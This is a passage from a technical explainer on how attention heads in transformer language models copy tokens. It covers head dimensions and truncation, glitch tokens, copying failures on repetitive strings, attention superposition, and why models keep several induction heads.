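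Truncation, which keeps only the strongest directions, comes closest to measuring how many dimensions copying needs. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues needed only 39.1 percent of the directions in the attention output to preserve over 99 percent of its benefit to prediction. For the residual stream, they needed 96.9 percent to meet the same standard. But this benefit is an average over ordinary text, so the discarded directions could still matter for copying rare tokens.

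Feucht and colleagues truncated the token lens in the same way. Although the sum of 80 OV matrices uses all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, keeping only the strongest 256 did not reduce accuracy on the analogies. According to slides from Bau Lab (2026), truncation did not improve accuracy either, and the concept lens, which also has full rank, does not isolate a true subspace. Two of the model's heads have 256 dimensions combined, but completing analogies within short word lists is much easier than copying any token. A more direct way to test capacity would be to truncate a copying head's value vectors and count how many different random tokens the model could still copy.

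## Which tokens do trained heads copy well, and which do they confuse?

Trained language models copy most common tokens reliably, even in random order, but they do worse on rare tokens and word fragments, and they almost always fail on a few tokens. Tokens similar to the copied one often gain probability too. Narrow heads could cause all of these errors, but so could poorly trained embeddings, attention to the wrong position, or other parts of the model that make a different token more likely.

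### Two tokens at one position

In the pattern A B … A, the induction head has to copy B without the trace of A at B's position. It can do this in at least two ways.

The first is to keep the two tokens in separate subspaces. B uses only some of the residual stream's dimensions, and the previous-token head writes a compressed copy of A into others. The induction head's key matrix reads A's dimensions and its value matrix reads B's. A rough copy of A is enough to find the right position, but the copy of B must be more exact.

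The second is subtraction, in which the previous-token head writes A with a minus sign, so the position holds B − A. The key matrix can reverse the sign, so the induction head can still match A. It then copies B − A to the last position, which already contains A because A is the current token, and the sum is (B − A) + A = B. This needs no separate subspace, but A has to pass through both heads at nearly its original size. If the induction head puts only half of its attention on B's position, only half of A cancels and the sum is B/2 + A/2.

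### Induction strength in a small model

An informal experiment tested these ideas on a two-layer model without feed-forward layers. The model has a width of 256 and eight 32-dimensional heads per layer. The prompts were ten random tokens, then A and B, then ten more random tokens and a final A. In the control prompts, the tokens before the final A were shuffled, so B almost never came right after A.

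The measure, induction strength, compares the odds of B after the two kinds of prompt:

strength = ln(odds of B after the original) − ln(odds of B after the shuffled control),

where the odds are p / (1 − p). A strength of 3 means that the pattern multiplies B's odds by about 20. B also occurs in the control, so the measure leaves out any boost that B gets just from being in the text.

The experiment tested each of the first 10,000 tokens of the vocabulary in 256 sequences as A and another 256 as B. Induction strength varied widely but was high for almost all the tokens in both roles, so the model does not save space by handling only a small set of tokens. If the model's input and output vectors were unrelated, the threshold formula for narrow heads implies that one head could store only about 1,700 token pairs. High strength across almost all 10,000 tokens is consistent with that limit,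 because a token can have a high induction strength without ranking first.

Variation among tokens was about equal in the roles of A and B. This fits subtraction, which needs accurate copies of both tokens, better than the separate-subspace scheme, which needs a more exact copy of B and so seems to predict more variation in that role. The evidence is weak because the measure describes the whole model. A's identity passes through more steps than B's, so small losses at each step could add up to the same variation, and several heads may also contribute. A sharper test would measure the induction head's output alone, which under subtraction should lower A's logit as well as raise B's. In GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn found a separate subspace for the previous token, which favours the separate-subspace scheme in that model.

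Tokens with output vectors similar to B's also gained. Their strength was about halfway between B's and that of random tokens. Because the scale is logarithmic, if B's odds rose a hundredfold and those of random tokens stayed the same, a similar token's odds would rise only tenfold. Strength dropped a lot from B to its nearest neighbour, but only a little from the nearest neighbour to the fifteenth.

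Overlapping codes produce the same shape. With random codes of 32 numbers and a vocabulary of GPT-2's size, the correct token scores 1, its closest rival about 0.65 and the fifteenth-closest about 0.57. But even a perfect copy, written exactly along B's output vector, would leak to tokens with similar output vectors. If a token's output vector is as long as B's and has a cosine of 0.5 with it, the token's logit would rise half as much as B's. The leak can be attributed to the head's 32 dimensions only if similar tokens gain more than this similarity explains.

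### Common and rare tokens

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, measured exact copying in Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In one version of the test, the prompt contained ten random tokens and a target, then ten other random tokens, then the first ten again. The model succeeded if it ranked the target as the most likely next token. With common whole words, every model with at least 410 million parameters succeeded more than 98 percent of the time, while the 160-million-parameter model succeeded 52 percent of the time.

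They then drew all of each prompt's tokens from a single block of 1,000 consecutive vocabulary entries. Tokenizers like Pythia's add frequent strings to the vocabulary first, so later entries tend to be rarer. Accuracy tended to fall with position in the vocabulary, with a correlation of about −0.7. Accuracy on whole words was higher than on any block, even the earliest, so frequency isn't the only thing that matters.

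Niu and colleagues conclude that induction depends on what A and B are, contrary to the rule as Olsson and colleagues stated it. Their result shows that the rule is not exact, but not whether the model failed at matching or at copying, because when the target was rare, all the tokens the model had to match were rare too.

The gap between common and rare tokens was largest when copying first appeared, at about 1,000 training steps. It then narrowed and settled after about 20,000 steps, at a similar size in all the models that could do the task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, list these models' head dimensions as 64 for the 410-million-parameter model, 256 for the 1-billion model and 80 for the 2.8-billion model. If narrow heads were the main cause, the gap should be clearly smaller at 256 dimensions than at 64. The models also differ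 in width and number of heads, so the comparison isn't clean, but it counts against the narrow-head explanation.

Training also encourages models to mix up some tokens. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained without the learning signal from tokens that copying could predict. In that paper, the input embeddings of "National" with and without a leading space have a cosine similarity of 0.84, and a model can learn to copy from both near-matches like these and exact matches. One version of the training therefore also left out tokens that closely resembled an earlier one, which removed 52.5 percent of all tokens from the training signal. A head that raises the scores of both forms of "National" may be doing what ordinary training rewards, even if it has enough dimensions to separate them.

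### Exact copies and paraphrases

A model can also produce a similar word because a different head supplied it. To distinguish heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy meanings, Feucht and colleagues gave each head two scores. They took prompts in which a random sequence occurs twice and corrupted them by replacing the first occurrence with other tokens, so that there was nothing to copy. They then inserted one head's output from the intact prompt into the model's run on the corrupted one. The token copying score is how much this raises the probability of the correct next token.

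The concept copying score measures how much a head raises the probability of the second token of a multi-token name when the model is about to write the first. A head that does this probably copies the whole name. Few heads scored highly on both this measure and the token copying score. In Llama-2-7B, heads with high token scores tended to attend to the next token to be copied (a correlation of 0.63), and heads with high concept scores tended to attend to the last token of a name (0.44).

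Feucht and colleagues disabled each group of heads separately and gave the models a list of ten words, followed by the first nine entries of a second list that repeated, translated or otherwise changed the words in the first. The models had to supply the tenth entry. In Llama-2-7B, copying random tokens required the token heads and translation required the concept heads, but the model could still copy English words or change them to capitals when either group was disabled. Apparently, either group can do these two tasks without the other.

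The division between token heads and concept heads was less clear in two other models. Disabling concept heads in OLMo-2-7B also damaged the copying of random tokens, and disabling token heads in Pythia-6.9B also damaged translation and synonyms. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, and the researchers suggest that its two kinds of head may not have fully separated.

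Near-misses that look alike can have different causes. After losing 32 token heads, Llama-2-7B wrote "many times" where the sentence it was copying had "many cases", because the remaining heads carried the meaning but not the exact words. From the output alone, this looks like a narrow head confusing two similar codes.

The researchers took the random tokens in these tests from real documents and shuffled them, to avoid tokens the models had barely seen. Common tokens therefore made up most of the test, so the results are weak evidence of how well heads copy the rest of the vocabulary.

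Tasks that look like copying may not need token-copying heads. Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models on tasks demonstrated by ten examples in the prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads hurt performance about as much as disabling random heads, as long as the heads that encode the task were left intact.

### Glitch tokens

Some tokens, now called glitch tokens, are so hard to copy that a model can't repeat them on request. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported the first well-known cases, in GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), they found them by accident while clustering embeddings, when they noticed a set of odd tokens close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Willison (2025) describes one from DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, " Nameeee", which the models took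 for an emoji or a mathematical expression when asked to repeat it.

The leading explanation is that these tokens were nearly absent from training. Developers often build a tokenizer on one collection of text and train the model on another, so a username that was common in the first may hardly occur in the second. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain what happens to such a token's vectors in an untied model. The input embedding stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero. Every training step lowers the scores of tokens that were not the answer, which changes the output vectors of all unseen tokens in much the same way, so they end up pointing in a similar direction. Copying then fails because the head receives little information about which token it is reading, and because whatever it writes to raise that token's logit also raises the logits of the other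 unseen tokens.

Land and Bartolo used these signs to pick out the most suspicious 2 percent of each vocabulary's tokens, then tested whether the model ever gave each one a probability of at least 1 percent when prompted to repeat it. Typically, 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary failed. They tested nearly every token in OLMo 7B, and 191 out of 49,575 failed.

Models that share a tokenizer offer the best comparison, because their heads have the same tokens to tell apart:

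| Tokenizer | Model | Suspicious tokens that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo 7B | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX 20B and its tokenizer were trained on the same collection of text, and the model has the fewest failures. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J but not in the GPT-2 models tested. This is strong evidence that training data matters more than vocabulary size.

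Pythia has too few barely trained tokens to explain a steady decline from common to rare tokens across the whole vocabulary. Milder undertraining might explain it, since the embedding measures in OLMo tracked a token's training frequency across the full range.

Training data isn't the whole explanation either. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) compared Llama 2 models of different sizes, which share a tokenizer, and found only 1,070 glitch tokens common to these models, an overlap of about a third. Some of the difference may come from tokens that narrowly pass or fail.

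### Repairing a token without touching the heads

A stricter test finds many more failures. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies and required an exact match. Between 7 and 10 percent of tokens failed, including 11,733 of 128,256 in Llama-3.1-8B and 16,884 of 248,320 in Qwen3.8-27B. The stricter standard probably explains much of the difference from the earlier figures, because a token can have a probability of 30 percent and still be less likely than another.

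Some of these tokens are fragments of common words rather than obscure usernames. One in Qwen3.8-27B is "rastructure", from "infrastructure". A model may have learned such a fragment well and still fail to repeat it on its own, because its training favours producing the whole word. GPT-3 also had trouble with similar fragments, such as "ertain" and "acebook".

Tang and colleagues repaired glitch tokens by feeding the model the same string as a sequence of other tokens, without changing its weights. This fixed about 82 percent of the tokens the model had failed to repeat. In a separate test of word-for-word copying on five models, accuracy on text containing glitch tokens rose from 39.5 to 65.7 percent. The same heads, with the same number of dimensions, could therefore copy many of these strings when they were written with other tokens.

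This does not fully rule out a fault in the heads. The replacement tokens all had to pass the repetition test, and a head short of capacity would also copy some tokens well and fail on others. A second repair, GlitchEdit, gives stronger evidence that the embeddings are at fault. This earlier method, which Tang and colleagues used for comparison, changes only the faulty token's embedding by mixing it with those of normal neighbours. It fixed about 56 percent of the tokens that had failed repetition, so for those tokens, at least, a better embedding was enough.

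### Copying from the wrong place

The opposite extreme is text with very few distinct tokens. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on copying strings built from two symbols. All three failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy often fell well below 50 percent on longer ones. Head dimension can't be the reason, because one dimension is enough to tell two symbols apart.

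Accuracy fell as the strings became more repetitive, which suggests that the errors come from the matching step. If the last few symbols occur in many places, they don't determine which position to copy from next. Wen and colleagues trained a small two-layer model on the task and looked at its attention on a string it had copied wrongly. The final head attended to the correct position but also to nearby wrong ones at regular intervals. The researchers then changed how the model represents position, giving each token a row and a column so that every source token shares a column with its copy. One-layer models with this change copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times the training length.

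Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found the same contrast with letters. Leading models copied random strings almost perfectly, but on long runs of one repeated letter they often wrote too many or stopped early. In such a run, the model only has to identify where to stop. Guo and colleagues also proved that widening the model can't solve this in one class of transformers, where position affects only the attention scores and the effect stays constant beyond some distance. With rounded arithmetic, adding one more letter to a long enough run leaves these models' next-token scores exactly the same. Most current models represent position differently, so the proof doesn't cover them, but small models that represent position the way they do also failed on long identical strings.

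### Telling the causes apart

The same wrong token can thus have at least four causes. Each predicts a different pattern inside the model and a different repair:

| Cause | What the model's internals should look like | What should repair the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attention target | The head attends mostly to another position | Setting the attention weights by hand |
| Poor embedding | The token fails in many heads and contexts | Changing the token's vectors and nothing else |
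| Competition from other components | The head's own output ranks the right token first, but the model's final output does not | Removing the competing contributions |
| Narrow head | Attention and embeddings are good, but the head's own output ranks a wrong token first | Giving the head's OV matrix a higher rank |

When a copy fails, the first thing to check is whether the head attends to the correct position. If all its attention is there, the next step is to compute the head's direct effect on the logits. If the correct token ranks first in that effect, the head copied correctly and the error comes from elsewhere in the model. Concept heads might be promoting a synonym, or a copy-suppressing head such as L10H7 in GPT-2 small might be lowering the correct token's logit.

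If the head's own output favors a wrong token, the main remaining explanations are poor embeddings and too few dimensions. Token frequency can't distinguish them, because both would cause more errors on rare tokens. Rare tokens have less well-trained embeddings, but a head with limited capacity would also lose accuracy on them first, because they contribute least to the average training loss. A fairer test would compare equally common tokens that differ only in how much their value vectors overlap with those of other tokens. A narrow head should confuse the pairs with the most overlap.

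Researchers could also train a replacement for the head's OV matrix with twice the rank, keeping the rest of the model fixed. They would need a second replacement at the original rank as a control, since extra training might help by itself. If only the higher-rank replacement fixed the errors, the original head had too few dimensions. Reducing the rank would also test this, because a head already at its limit would make new errors after losing only a few dimensions.

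## Do several heads share the work of carrying a token?

If one head has too few dimensions to copy a token accurately, several heads can attend to the same position. How much the extra heads help depends on which directions of the residual stream each head reads and writes.

### Two heads as one wider head

Suppose two heads in the same layer put all their attention on one position, where the residual stream is x. Together they add

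W_O1 W_V1 x + W_O2 W_V2 x

to the current position. A single head would add exactly the same vector if its value matrix stacked the two value matrices and its output matrix set the two output matrices side by side. In GPT-2 small, this combined head would pass on 128 numbers instead of 64. With H heads the number rises to H × d_head, up to the width of the residual stream. The 12 heads of a GPT-2 small layer add up to the full width, so together they could in principle copy everything at the source position.

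The pair gets all 128 dimensions only if the subspaces the two heads read share no dimensions. If the second head reads the same 64-dimensional subspace as the first, its value vector is a linear transformation of the first head's, with W_V2 = M W_V1 for some 64-by-64 matrix M. The sum of their outputs is then (W_O1 + W_O2 M) W_V1 x, which depends on only 64 numbers. If the two subspaces share r dimensions, the pair passes on 128 − r dimensions.

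The heads also have to write in different directions. If both had the same output matrix W_O, together they would add W_O (W_V1 + W_V2) x, and later layers would receive only the sum of the two value vectors, which still has only 64 numbers.

Heads can meet these conditions without coordinating. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space almost never share a direction, so even two heads with random weights together pass on 128 independent numbers.

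With random codes, adding a second GPT-2 head lowers the overlap between a typical token's code and the most similar other code from about 0.5 to about 0.35. It also raises the number of tokens that the heads can average equally and still identify from about three to about six. The gain is smaller for arbitrary pairs of tokens, because all 12 heads together reach the full-rank limit of about 28,700 pairs, only 3.3 times as many as one head.

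### When heads share their values

Many newer models restrict this division through grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix but keep their own query and output matrices. If the heads in a group attend to the same position, they all receive the same value vector v, and together they add

(W_O1 + W_O2 + …) v.

A group of heads can take only d_head numbers from one position, however many heads it has, so a layer with G groups can take at most G × d_head.

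| Model | Query heads per layer | Separate sets of values | Most numbers a layer can take from one position | Share of the model's width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 768 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b and 20b | 64 | 8 | 512 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 128 | 1 | 512 | 7% |

In a gpt-oss layer, heads from eight different groups can split a token's identity between them, but the eight heads within a group can't. Those eight heads can still carry eight different tokens, because each has its own query and can attend to a different position. Grouped-query attention therefore limits how heads split one token much more than how they divide up the positions in a text.

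### Previous-token attention across several heads

The most direct evidence about how trained heads divide a token among themselves comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, trained a small language model and split its weights into simple parts. The model has four layers, a width of 768, six heads of 128 dimensions per layer, a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and tied embeddings.

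Their method approximates each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part reads one direction v and writes one direction u, as in singular value decomposition, but the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. The parts are trained so that only a few matter at any position. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should leave the model's output nearly the same. To enforce this, the method searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most. The final decomposition used about 10,000 parts, and an average of 205 mattered at each position.

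The method treats the query matrices of all six heads in a layer as one large matrix, and does the same for keys, values and outputs. A single part can therefore span several heads.

In layer 1, counting from zero, one query part (q:316) matters at 96.7 percent of positions and one key part (k:329) at 99.8 percent. Together they raise the match score of recent tokens and have a weak or negative effect on distant ones, as previous-token attention requires. Both parts have their largest weights in head 1, which places about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, but they also have substantial weights in other heads.

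Bushnaq and colleagues then removed query parts one at a time and measured the change in average attention. Only removing q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. When they subtracted just this query-key pair's contribution from the match scores, attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head that had attended to them strongly or moderately. This is strong evidence that one mechanism directs several heads to the same nearby positions.

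It leaves open whether those heads carry the same information. To find out, the researchers compared the subspaces that the heads' OV matrices read from and write to, using a score that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They gave more weight to directions along which the model's activations vary more, because overlap in a direction that carries no information is irrelevant. Unrelated heads don't score zero. Without the weighting, Bushnaq and colleagues derived an expected score for random heads of

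d_head / (d_model + d_head + 1) = 128 / 897 ≈ 0.143,

and 1,000 simulated pairs of random matrices gave the same value. For the weighted score they had no formula and relied on simulation.

The researchers left out head 4, which hardly takes part in previous-token attention. Among the other five heads, the reading subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and the writing subspaces about as much as random ones or slightly more. Head 1's reading subspace overlapped with those of heads 0 and 2 at about the random level, and much less with the others. The researchers call these effects very weak and conclude only that the results weakly suggest the heads read distinct subspaces, possibly because several heads can read more information than one.

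Five random 128-dimensional subspaces together span 640 of the model's 768 dimensions, so the heads can overlap as much as random subspaces do and still have enough capacity to divide the work. The result is evidence against these heads being near-copies of one another. But heads with random weights would get similar scores, so it doesn't show that training arranged a division or that later layers use the separate pieces. The random baseline for the weighted score can also be high if activations vary mostly along a few directions, because unrelated heads would then read much of the same information.

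It is also unclear why this model would need several heads to carry a token's identity. Its embeddings are tied, and each head has 128 dimensions, whereas about 22 are enough to tell its tokens apart by the estimate for random codes. If the heads divide information about the previous token, much of it is probably something other than identity, such as information about the token's context computed by the first layer.

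The decomposition is imperfect. When the researchers kept only the parts their method marked as important, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. With a long enough search, they also found combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal drastically changed the output.

### Two meanings of superposition

Researchers use the word superposition both for the overlap of token codes inside one head and for the sharing of behaviours between heads. In the second sense, often called attention superposition, a single behaviour is spread over several heads while each head takes part in several behaviours, so a layer can have more behaviours than heads. Either can occur without the other. For example, a layer could copy its whole vocabulary through one head, with overlapping codes and no sharing between heads, or spread a rule about a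 single token over three heads, with no overlapping codes.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an online discussion that previous-token heads seem, on casual inspection, mostly to attend to the previous token, especially in larger models. This is compatible with Goodfire's result, because a head can have one main job while other heads share some of it. But Olah also thought attention heads can exhibit superposition, and head 1 in Goodfire's model attends to punctuation and line breaks as well as to the previous token.

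The idea of attention superposition goes back to a toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens, with some patterns made more common than chance. Each pattern was a skip-trigram, in which an earlier token and the current token together determine the next one. Two examples are:

- 0 … 1 → 4
- 0 … 2 → 5

Both patterns begin with 0, which makes them hard for a single head to handle. A head that attends only to 0 writes the same output whether the current token is 1 or 2, because its value vector depends only on 0. When there were more such patterns than heads, the trained models spread each pattern over at least two heads, which Anthropic interpreted as superposition.

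Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) corrected this reading. Two heads turned out to be enough for a large number of these patterns, with no error:

1. The first head always attends to the current token and writes the completion that would be right if a 0 had occurred earlier. At token 1 it raises the logit of 4, and at token 2 that of 5.
2. The second head attends to 0 if there is one, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output, so the two cancel.

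The heads therefore compute a condition, "if 0 has occurred", and the number of patterns no longer matters. The researchers became unsure whether superposition was the right description. In practice, trained models divided the patterns between the two heads instead of giving each head one of these jobs. The correction matters for copying because a head that seems to suppress a token may only be cancelling another head's output, and neither head can be understood alone.

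*Gated Attention Blocks*, a follow-up study, tried to undo the sharing. One of its models had four heads and five patterns. Four of the patterns each used a single head, and the fifth needed all four heads. The study trained a replacement layer with eight heads and a penalty for using several heads to attend from one position to another. Each pattern then used one head. The study did not thoroughly compare this layer with an ordinary eight-head layer, so some of the improvement may come from having more heads.

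The same study mentions a different form of sharing, which Greenspan and Wynroe proposed in 2023, for tasks where the answer depends on several earlier tokens. In their task, two positions in a text hold signal tokens from 1 to 4, and the model has to name the pair. There are ten possible pairs, counting repeats. In models with two heads, the heads usually learned opposite orders of preference. One attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1, and the other attended to 1 first and 2 last. Between them they attended to both signal tokens, and each head's choice also showed that the tokens it ranked higher were absent.

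A critic pointed out that one head can do the whole task. It attends equally to both signal tokens, and each token adds 2 to the score of every pair that contains it, or 3 to the pair in which it appears twice. If the text contains 3 and 4, the pair (3, 4) scores 4, the pairs (3, 3) and (4, 4) score 3, and all others score 2 or less. If the text contains 3 twice, (3, 3) scores 6 and the next-highest pairs score 4. The table of scores has four rows, one per signal token, so a head with four dimensions can store it. Each head in the main experiment had five dimensions, so the heads did not need to share the work. A model with two one-dimensional heads also solved the task, and neither of those heads could have stored this table alone.

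Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) described a toy model that more closely resembles ordinary superposition. The researchers created five "true" heads, each with its own attention pattern and OV weights, and trained a model with only two heads to imitate their combined output. Training could adjust only how the five true heads were mixed into the two, so each true head had two mixing weights, which the researchers plotted as a point in the plane. The five points were arranged much like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where five sparse features shared two dimensions.

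Superposition in this toy model depended on sparse OV weights, with most entries equal to zero, and tended not to appear when the weights were dense. A head that copies any token in the vocabulary seems closer to the dense case, so the model gives little reason to expect superposition among general copying heads. The model was also given its attention patterns, while a real head has to compute them from queries and keys.

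### Sharing in trained language models

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic later looked for attention superposition in a real 18-layer language model. In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 report of preliminary results, they trained a 100,000-feature replacement for an attention layer. Each feature reads the strength of a direction at the source position, moves that strength to later positions using its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes a direction there.

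For comparison, they trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often connected tokens with no apparent relation. The researchers treated this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. Some gap was expected, because a feature that can combine heads is more flexible. Duplicate heads could also produce part of the gap, since adding two noisy versions of the same attention pattern can give a cleaner one.

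The features also gave a way to estimate how many dimensions each behaviour needs. Each feature carries one dimension, so a behaviour that copies many kinds of information should appear as a cluster of features with nearly the same mixture of heads. Induction features clustered strongly and relied mainly on known induction heads. Cluster sizes followed a smooth distribution with no gap between small and large, even as Jermyn and colleagues varied the number of clusters over several orders of magnitude. They had expected many small clusters for simple rules such as skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying.

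Models may therefore have no separate class of high-dimensional copying behaviours. Some induction behaviours could move large parts of the residual stream, and others only a few dimensions. But the cluster sizes count learned features, and a feature doesn't have to correspond to one dimension that the model uses.

Heads may also share the work across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, the layers with the clearest induction heads. It used about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They consider this significant evidence that the layers represent some things jointly. However, the number of active features would also fall if the layers simply repeated the same information, because a single feature could describe a token whose identity appears in the value vectors of both.

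*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* measured sharing unit by unit, where a unit is one of the small one-direction heads described earlier. Its method, low-rank sparse attention, replaces the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units, of which only the 64 most active contribute at any position. Queries and keys keep their original 64 dimensions, because performance fell sharply with fewer. Groups of 64 units share the same queries and keys to save parameters.

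The paper then traced each unit back to the original heads and counted how few heads could account for 90 percent of it:

| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| 1 | about one half |
| 2 | about one quarter |
| 3 | about one eighth |
| more than 3 | about one eighth |

The main text describes about 25 percent of units as shared between heads, but in the table that figure matches only the units that need three or more heads. The count also depends on the threshold, since a unit that gets 85 percent of its output from one head counts as shared.

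One of the units copies "you" after words such as "thank" or "with" if "you" followed the same word earlier. It draws almost equally on two heads in layer 5, L5H0 and L5H7, although L5H0 had more than six times as much influence on induction overall. The rest of the token's identity would have to come from other units, so this example shows two heads contributing to the same direction, not each carrying a different part of "you".

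These units may not match the model's own mechanisms exactly. In one test, the replacement left 11.3 percent of the variance in the attention output unexplained. This rose to 12.4 percent when the replacement was restricted to the original queries and keys, so the version trained without this restriction had learned attention patterns that the original heads do not have.

### Why would a model keep several copying heads?

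Trained models often seem to have more copying heads than they need. In the small model studied in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), many heads in the second layer became strong induction heads. Removing any single head except the strongest had almost no visible effect. But keeping one head and switching off all the others in the layer showed that each head contributed, and that the contributions roughly added up.

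*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise found that removing one induction head had little effect on a model's ability to recognise a pattern, but removing more than three effectively destroyed it. The number of heads that must be removed varies between models. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads reduced what models gain from repetition by between 3.6 and 63.7 percent.

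The softmax can produce this kind of apparent redundancy without any spare heads. Suppose four heads each raise the copied token's logit by 5, and all other tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary have equal logits:

| Heads removed | Lead of the copied token | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 15 | 98.5% |
| 2 | 10 | 30% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.3% |

Removing heads one at a time makes the first seem dispensable and the second vital, although all four do the same amount of work. This test therefore does little to explain why a model has several heads. Three explanations are plausible.

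The first explanation is capacity. Heads that read different directions give a token more dimensions, which would help most in a model with untied embeddings. By the earlier estimate, a typical token in such a model needs between about 66 and 112 dimensions, which is more than one 64-dimensional head has but fewer than two have together. In a model with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2 or Goodfire's, one head should have enough dimensions if it carries only token identity. This explanation also can't apply to heads in the same group under grouped-query attention.

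Several heads may also share the work because together they make a copy less noisy, though this helps only with some kinds of noise. If two heads read the same subspace, their codes have the same overlaps, so adding their outputs doubles the interference along with the correct score. If they read different subspaces, the interference partly cancels, but that benefit comes from having 128 dimensions instead of 64, which is the capacity explanation again.

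A duplicate head does help when the heads attend to different wrong tokens. Suppose each of two heads gives 60 percent of its attention to the right token and 40 percent to a wrong one, and the wrong tokens differ. The right token has 1.5 times the weight of the wrong one in each head's output, but three times the weight of either wrong one in the sum. Goodfire's researchers considered whether several heads attend to the previous token for robustness to noise, but found very little redundancy in what the heads read.

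The heads may also copy in different contexts, and this explanation has the most varied support. Low-rank sparse attention yields separate units for induction on last names, on abbreviations, after "and" or "with", and in Italian. Jermyn and colleagues found a separate cluster for induction in program code. When they tried to reproduce attention patterns from simple matches between queries and keys, nearly all of the contribution came from about a thousand induction features, including one for surnames and one for syllables within words that start with C or K. Adler showed that several heads with short keys can store more relations than one, so dividing the matching this way could help a model even if every head copies in the same manner.

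Goodfire's model provides a clear example outside induction. The query part that drives previous-token attention also combines with a key part that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they make most heads in the layer attend to these boundaries, but at different distances. Two heads attend a few tokens back, while head 4 seems able to attend much further back, so the heads bring in different tokens through the same mechanism.

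Specialisation by context is far from complete, however. Many induction features in Jermyn and colleagues' replacement layer had almost identical mixtures of heads, so the same few heads handle many kinds of induction. The explanations can also be true at the same time, since two heads that specialise in different contexts may both attend to the right token where those contexts overlap.

The errors that appear after removing a head would help distinguish these explanations. If heads divide a token's identity, the model should start to confuse, in every context, tokens whose codes are close together in the remaining directions. If extra heads mainly reduce noise, all tokens should lose some of their lead, and errors should be most common where attention is least certain. If heads specialise by context, copying should fail in some kinds of text and survive in others, regardless of the token.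 The removal experiments above report overall performance, which falls in all three cases, so they don't show which explanation is right.
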